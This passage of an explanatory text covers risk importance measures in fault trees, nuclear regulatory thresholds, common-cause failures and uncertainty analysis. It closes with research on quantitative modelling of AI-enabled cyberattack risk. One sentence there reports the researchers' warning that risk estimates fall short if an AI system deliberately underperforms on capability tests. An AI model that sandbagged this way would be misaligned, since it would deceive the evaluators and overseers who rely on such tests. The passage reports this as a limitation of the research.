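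Many decisions affect several basic events at once, but the five measures cannot be summed across a group. The criticalities of A and B sum to 1.49, which would mean removing more than all of the risk. Making both pumps perfect would remove 87 percent, the same as making A alone perfect, because only D would remain in either case. If A and B both fail, the top event is certain and their joint RAW is 126.7, far more than the sum of their individual RAWs, 8.9 and 12.8.

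Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure (DIM) for such decisions. It is the share of a small change in the top event's probability that comes from e:

DIM(e) = Birnbaum(e) × dp(e) / Σ Birnbaum(v) × dp(v)

Here dp is the small change in an event's probability, and the sum runs over all basic events v. The shares add up to 1, and a group's DIM is the sum of its members' values.

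DIM depends on how the analyst assumes the probabilities change. If every probability falls by 1 percent, the shares are 47 percent for A, 33 for B, 13 for C and 7 for D. B and C together account for 46 percent, so the standby pump and its power supply matter almost as much as the main pump. If every probability falls by the same small amount, D's share is 79 percent. The first set of shares is proportional to criticality and the second to Birnbaum importance, so DIM takes almost no extra computing once those measures are known.

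DIM can also be applied to the parameters that determine the probabilities. If two pumps of the same model share one estimated failure rate, a change in that rate affects both basic events, and DIM combines the effects. But it is accurate only for small changes, because it ignores how changes interact. For a major redesign, the analyst has to recalculate the top event's probability.

### Thresholds in US nuclear regulation

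A US federal rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets nuclear plants relax special requirements for equipment of low safety significance. The *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry association, gives a method for classifying components. A component is a candidate for the safety-significant class if it exceeds any of three thresholds. The guideline includes an example of a motor-operated valve.

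| Criterion | Threshold | Example valve |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Fussell-Vesely values for all of the component's basic events, including common-cause events | 0.005 | 0.01082 |
| Highest RAW among its individual basic events | 2 | 1.7 |
| Highest RAW among its common-cause events | 20 | 54 |

The valve qualifies on two criteria, although its own failures have RAW values below 2. The threshold for common-cause events is higher because each one disables two or more redundant lines of equipment at once. NEI also accepts RRW instead of Fussell-Vesely, and a criticality of 0.005 corresponds to an RRW of about 1.005.

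The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers plants to NEI's method in its Regulatory Guide 1.201. According to the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)* list, the guide's 2006 revision is still the latest, although a June 2025 review identified issues for future consideration. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC has since proposed wider changes to its reactor regulations, including Part 50, which contains the rule.

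The thresholds have no firm theoretical basis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the NRC's chairman, called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that different applications used different cutoffs, whose relationship to core damage frequency was unknown. The difficulty arises partly because the measures are ratios. A RAW of 2 means an extra 10⁻⁶ core damage accidents per year at a plant whose core damage frequency is 10⁻⁶ per year, but a hundred times as many at a plant whose frequency is 10⁻⁴.

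The committee also warned that a group of components can be significant even if none of them is individually. NEI's method partly addresses this with a sensitivity study, in which analysts examine the combined effect of relaxing the requirements for all the low-significance components. An expert panel then reviews the classification, considering plant information that is not in the risk model.

Overestimating one risk can also make others look less important. Suppose a cautious analyst gave D a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001. The top event's probability would rise to 0.106, and the RAW of A would fall from 8.9 to 1.5, below the threshold of 2, although nothing about the pump had changed. The RAWs of B and C would also fall below 2. All three events would still exceed the Fussell-Vesely threshold in this small system, but in a plant model with thousands of events, some components could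 fall below both thresholds. NEI gives the example of a plant where a deliberately pessimistic flooding analysis dominates the results, and tells analysts to calculate the measures both with and without it.

### How truncation lowers RAW

Truncation, which discards cut sets below a chosen probability, can badly understate RAW even when it hardly affects the top event's probability. Software applies this cutoff using each event's normal probability, whereas RAW sets the probability of the event being assessed to 1. A cut set may therefore be discarded only because that event is normally unlikely.

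Suppose the running example had another cut set, containing a very rare event E with probability 10⁻⁶ and an event F with probability 0.01. Their joint probability is 10⁻⁸, about a millionth of the total, so discarding the cut set would barely change the top event's probability. But if E were certain, that probability would be 0.0178, which gives E a RAW of 2.3. After truncation, E no longer appears in any cut set, so its RAW falls from above NEI's threshold to 1 and the component looks irrelevant.

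Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009) argue in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation* that analysts need to reconsider truncation rules designed for core damage probability before using them for importance measures. A direct remedy is to set an event's probability to 1 before generating the cut sets, so that the software keeps the ones that matter for that event's importance. This means solving the model again for each event, which takes a long time when there are thousands.

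### RAW and common-cause failures

RAW is also ambiguous when components can fail from a shared cause. If a pump has broken down for an unknown reason, an identical pump beside it may have the same defect, but if the first pump is out of service for planned maintenance, its absence is no evidence about the second pump's condition. The formula P(top if e) / P(top) does not specify which case applies.

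Fault trees usually represent common-cause failure by replacing each pump's basic event with an OR gate. One input is the pump's independent failure, and the others are events that disable several pumps together. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, describe three ways to calculate RAW from this structure:

- "No CCF" sets only the independent failure to certain and leaves the common-cause events at their normal probabilities. It suits planned maintenance, or a breakdown whose cause cannot affect the other pumps.
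- "Conditional CCF" raises the probability of each common-cause event to its value given that one pump has failed. It suits a breakdown that might have a shared cause.
- "Full CCF" treats every common-cause event involving the pump as certain. This is very pessimistic for a single pump, but it suits an analysis that removes a whole system.

A component's RAW can vary by a factor of about 100 depending on why the component is assumed to be unavailable. Suppose there are two identical pumps, either of which is sufficient, and each fails with probability 0.01, of which 0.0005 comes from a shared cause. Both fail with probability about 0.00059. If one pump is out for maintenance, the other fails with probability 0.01 and the RAW is 17. If one has broken down for an unknown reason, the probability of the common-cause event rises to 0.0005/0.01 = 0.05 and the RAW is 100. If the common-cause event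 is certain, the RAW is about 1,700.

RiskSpectrum lets analysts choose a treatment for each type of group, such as the failure modes of one component or all the equipment in a room. In the companion program that tracks risk while a plant runs, staff can record that a pump failure might have a shared cause, which raises the calculated risk. If the other pumps then pass a test, the program returns to the "No CCF" (no common-cause failure) calculation.

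Components can depend on each other in ways other than common-cause failure. In *Calculation of the System Unavailability Measures of Component Importance*, Andrews and Lunt (2024) analyse a cooling system in which two pumps share the load, so the failure of one puts more strain on the other. They model the dependent components separately, tracking how the components' states change over time, and feed the results into a BDD. They can then calculate Birnbaum importance, criticality, RAW and RRW without assuming that all basic events are independent.

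## How uncertain is the result when failure data are scarce?

Analysts rarely know the probabilities of basic events exactly, and they have the least data on the rarest failures. Suppose the valve in the running example (D) has never jammed in 500 trials. Dividing failures by trials gives an estimated probability of zero, but 500 trials are too few to show that the valve cannot jam.

The Jeffreys estimate avoids an estimate of zero by adding half a failure and one trial to the record. This gives 0.5/501, or about 0.001, the value used for D so far. The true probability could be several times higher. If it were 0.006, the valve would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 500 trials without jamming, because 0.994⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so 0.006 is the 95 percent upper limit. Using this limit for D raises the top event's probability from 0.0079 to 0.0129.

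### Estimating a probability from little evidence

The Jeffreys estimate is an example of Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior distribution (how plausible each value seemed before the new evidence) and revises it as evidence arrives. For a failure probability, the prior is often a beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose mean is a/(a + b). After k failures in n trials, the mean becomes

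(a + k) / (a + b + n).

With so few failures, the choice of prior strongly affects the answer. The Jeffreys prior sets a and b to 0.5. A flat prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, sets both to 1 and gives 1/502, about twice the Jeffreys estimate.

Generic failure databases, which pool records from many plants, can supply a more informative prior. If the analyst knows only the average from the database, SAPHIRE offers a prior that keeps this average but is otherwise as vague as possible. For small probabilities, a is about 0.5 and b follows from the average. If one database gives an average of 0.01 and another gives 0.0001, the estimates after 500 trials without a failure are about 0.0009 and 0.00009, so the trials reduce a hundredfold disagreement to a tenfold one. But the valves in a database may differ from this one in design, age or maintenance, and a larger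 database does not necessarily correct for that.

If no comparable records exist, analysts ask specialists for a best estimate and a plausible range, a method called expert elicitation. The ranges tend to be too narrow, and without recorded failures there is little to check the answers against.

### Carrying the uncertainty through the tree

Analysts usually use Monte Carlo sampling to find how uncertain inputs affect the top event:

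1. Give each basic event's probability a distribution.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Solve the tree with those values, using cut sets or a BDD.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times.
5. Report the mean of the results and percentiles such as the 5th, 50th and 95th.

This differs from direct Monte Carlo estimation of the top event, which draws whether each event occurs rather than how probable it is.

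The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's SAPHIRE manual gives the example of a system that fails if either of two components fails. The first component's failure probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.002, and the second's follows a normal distribution with mean 0.005 and standard deviation 0.001. Each draw takes one value from each distribution and adds them to approximate the system's failure probability. The first draw gives 0.00042 and 0.00500, for a total of 0.00542. With 200 draws, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the totals are 0.0039 and 0.0078, close to the exact 0.0041 and 0.0079. Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally likely bands and draws once from each band, gives similar accuracy with 50 draws.

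Another event may contribute more uncertainty than the one with the least data. If D is the only uncertain input in the running example and has the Jeffreys distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the top event's probability are 0.0069 and 0.0107. Suppose instead that only the main pump's failure probability (A) is uncertain. Analysts often describe such uncertainty with a lognormal distribution and state its spread as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a mean of 0.1 and an error factor of 3, the top event's percentiles are 0.0028 and 0.0175, a range almost four times as wide. More pump data would therefore narrow the result more than further valve tests.

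### When components share one estimate

Analysts usually estimate the failure probability, q, of two identical pumps from the same data, so if the estimate is too high for one pump, it is too high for the other. This dependence is called state-of-knowledge correlation. The SAPHIRE manual traces the argument to a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, who called it a "lack of knowledge" dependency.

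The correlation matters when a cut set contains both pumps. For a given q, they both fail with probability q², and the mean of a square is larger than the square of the mean:

mean of q² = (mean of q)² + variance of q.

If q is lognormally distributed, the mean of q² is e^(σ²) times the square of the mean of q, where σ = ln(error factor)/1.645. This ratio is about 1.6 for an error factor of 3 and 7.1 for an error factor of 10. With three identical pumps, even an error factor of 3 makes the mean probability that all three fail 3.8 times the cube of the mean of q.

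SAPHIRE handles this with correlation classes. The analyst puts all events estimated from the same data into one class, and in each round the program draws a single value for the whole class. Separate draws would understate the mean and usually the spread. Suppose the estimates for pumps A and B in the running example came from the same data and are always wrong by the same factor, with an error factor of 3. The mean probability that both fail rises from 0.005 to 0.0078, and that of the top event rises from 0.0079 to 0.0106.

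### Common-cause failure and its data

State-of-knowledge correlation comes from the analyst's uncertainty about q, so it would disappear if q were known exactly. Common-cause failure would still be possible, because a flaw in a shared maintenance procedure could disable both pumps.

In the earlier RAW example with two identical pumps, each pump fails with probability 0.01, and 5 percent of those failures come from a shared cause. Each pump therefore fails independently with probability 0.0095, and both fail with probability

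0.0005 + 0.9995 × 0.0095² ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁴,

almost six times the 10⁻⁴ that full independence would give. Most of this comes from the shared cause, so the result depends heavily on the 5 percent. If the share were 10 percent, the probability would be about 1.1 × 10⁻³.

A single plant has too few common-cause failures to estimate that share, so regulators pool their records. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a database from nine countries with 202 reactor units, about 48 percent of the world's total. The database measures experience in group-years, where a group is a set of similar components that do the same job in one system.

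| Component type | Common-cause events | Events in which the whole group failed | Group-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifugal pumps | 460 | 48 | 40,242 |
| Diesel generators | 394 | 36 | 7,259 |
| Check valves | 124 | 15 | 25,048 |
| Digital control equipment | 10 | 5 | 59 |
| All types in the database | 2,197 | 173 | 209,430 |

The database records about one event per group every hundred years, but most events only weakened components or left some working. Across all types, a whole group failed about once in 1,200 group-years. In another 267 events, at least two components failed completely but others in the group did not.

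The pooled data also showed that complete common-cause failures come mainly from human actions in design or operation rather than manufacturing defects. But the plants differ in design, maintenance and regulation, and a minor fault that one country reports may go unreported in another. Analysts must also turn written descriptions of damaged components into numbers. In trial calculations for pumps and diesel generators, Chatri and colleagues obtained estimates similar to other published ones. They also found that some data sets mixed groups with significantly different failure rates, and that analysts had to discard records that did not apply to their plant.

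### Intervals and fuzzy numbers

Scarce data may not justify a probability distribution, which specifies how likely each value of an input is. An interval needs only a lowest and a highest value. In a coherent tree, raising a basic event's probability can never lower the top event's, so two calculations are enough to bound the result, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest. If every probability in the running example could be up to 20 percent lower or higher, the top event's probability would lie between 0.0052 and 0.0111.

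State-of-knowledge correlation does not change these limits, because the calculation already sets all inputs to their lowest or highest values together. However, the interval does not provide a mean or show how likely the extremes are.

A fuzzy number gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which describes how well the value fits a statement such as "about 0.1". The membership of a triangular fuzzy number rises steadily from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the best estimate and falls back to 0 at the highest value. These degrees are not probabilities, so a fuzzy result can't give the chance that the top event's probability exceeds a safety limit.

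Dang and colleagues calculate with fuzzy numbers by cutting them into intervals. The cut at level α contains every value with a membership of at least α. For each level, their method solves the tree once with the lower ends of all the input intervals and once with the upper ends. If each input in the running example is a triangle that extends 20 percent either side of its best estimate, the results are:

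| Membership level | Lowest top-event probability | Highest top-event probability |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 0.0052 | 0.0111 |
| 0.5 | 0.0065 | 0.0094 |
| 1 | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |

Ten levels need only 20 solutions of the tree, which any program for ordinary fault trees can compute. Many earlier methods approximated each intermediate result with a triangle, which generally overestimated the top event's probability by an unknown amount. The new method avoids this error at the levels it calculates.

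Dang and colleagues tested the method on 125 randomly generated trees with an average of 239 nodes, using ten levels and the same 20 percent triangles. Most trees took less than three seconds. The experiments measured speed, and because the researchers chose the fuzzy ranges themselves, the results can't show whether such ranges describe real uncertainty well. The researchers take the fuzzy inputs as given and leave open which method of representing uncertainty suits which situation, so someone still has to decide how wide the triangle should be for a valve that has never failed.

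### Causes missing from the tree

Monte Carlo sampling, intervals and fuzzy numbers all vary the inputs to a fixed tree, so they cannot reveal a cause that the analyst left out. Suppose debris could block the water supply to both pumps with probability 0.005, independently of the other failures, but the tree omits this event. The true probability of the top event would be 0.0129, as high as when D was at its upper limit. Taking more Monte Carlo draws would make the estimate for the incomplete tree more precise, but it would still leave out the blockage.

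### AI risk models

These difficulties are worse when estimating the risks of AI, where almost no failure frequencies exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) proposes a method for estimating how much harm people could cause with AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, the paper multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

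Both papers use Bayesian networks instead of fault trees as the overall model. In a Bayesian network, each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it, so the model can represent dependence between events directly. The network can also contain small fault-tree structures, such as an OR gate for two ways of breaking into a computer system.

The researchers divided each cyberattack into at most 14 steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Every included step must succeed for the attack to succeed, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the previous step succeeded. The researchers rejected attack trees, the security counterpart of fault trees, because a tree would have described one particular computer network, which could not represent the variety of real targets, and would have required data and expert estimates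 that were unavailable.

The estimates for attacks without AI came from historical reports and expert review. To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked how each input would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve cybersecurity test problems up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts answered for one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware to extort money from small companies. A full set was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. The experts made their estimates alone, discussed them and then revised them. Each answer included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two limits.

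The researchers fitted distributions to these answers and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling. For each draw, they took all the inputs from one randomly chosen expert, so that an optimist's low estimates were used together. Correlation classes in SAPHIRE serve a similar purpose.

For the other eight scenarios, a language model answered in the roles of five invented experts. On the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The two groups' estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities.

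In two scenarios, the calculated risk fell when attackers used the best AI of late 2025. Murray and colleagues say this happened partly because the simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers, and partly because these experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the original ones. Narrowing a skewed range can lower its mean. For example, reducing a lognormal distribution's error factor from 10 to 3 while keeping its median fixed cuts the mean by more than half. The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

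The sampled ranges also leave out some sources of error. Bayesian networks can include a "leak" term for causes outside the model, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. The whole set of models also shares a state-of-knowledge correlation. Murray and colleagues warn that all the models will underestimate the risk if tests fail to bring out an AI system's full abilities or if the system deliberately underperforms.

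Researchers also disagree about how to structure such models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other models suit each kind of AI risk. Classical risk assessment assumes that analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system can fail, which is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a pump. Because the models cover only some possible scenarios, many of their results may be lower bounds on the total risk.

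The choice of structure can matter more than the uncertainty in any single input. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a success probability of 0.5. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds with probability 0.03. If one underlying skill decides them all, so that they succeed or fail together, the probability is 0.5. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models assume independent inputs but that this assumption can rarely be justified, since an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Modelling the dependence takes a lot of work, because ten inputs have 45 pairs that might be correlated. In the cyberattack models, experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded, which helps only if they adjust their answers accordingly.

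Researchers also cannot settle the dispute by checking predictions against outcomes, because the catastrophes the models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. If the models rank the possible safeguards in the same order, that ranking may be enough to choose a safeguard, even when the damage estimates differ widely. But agreement is weaker evidence if the models rely on the same experts and test results, because they could all be wrong in the same direction.
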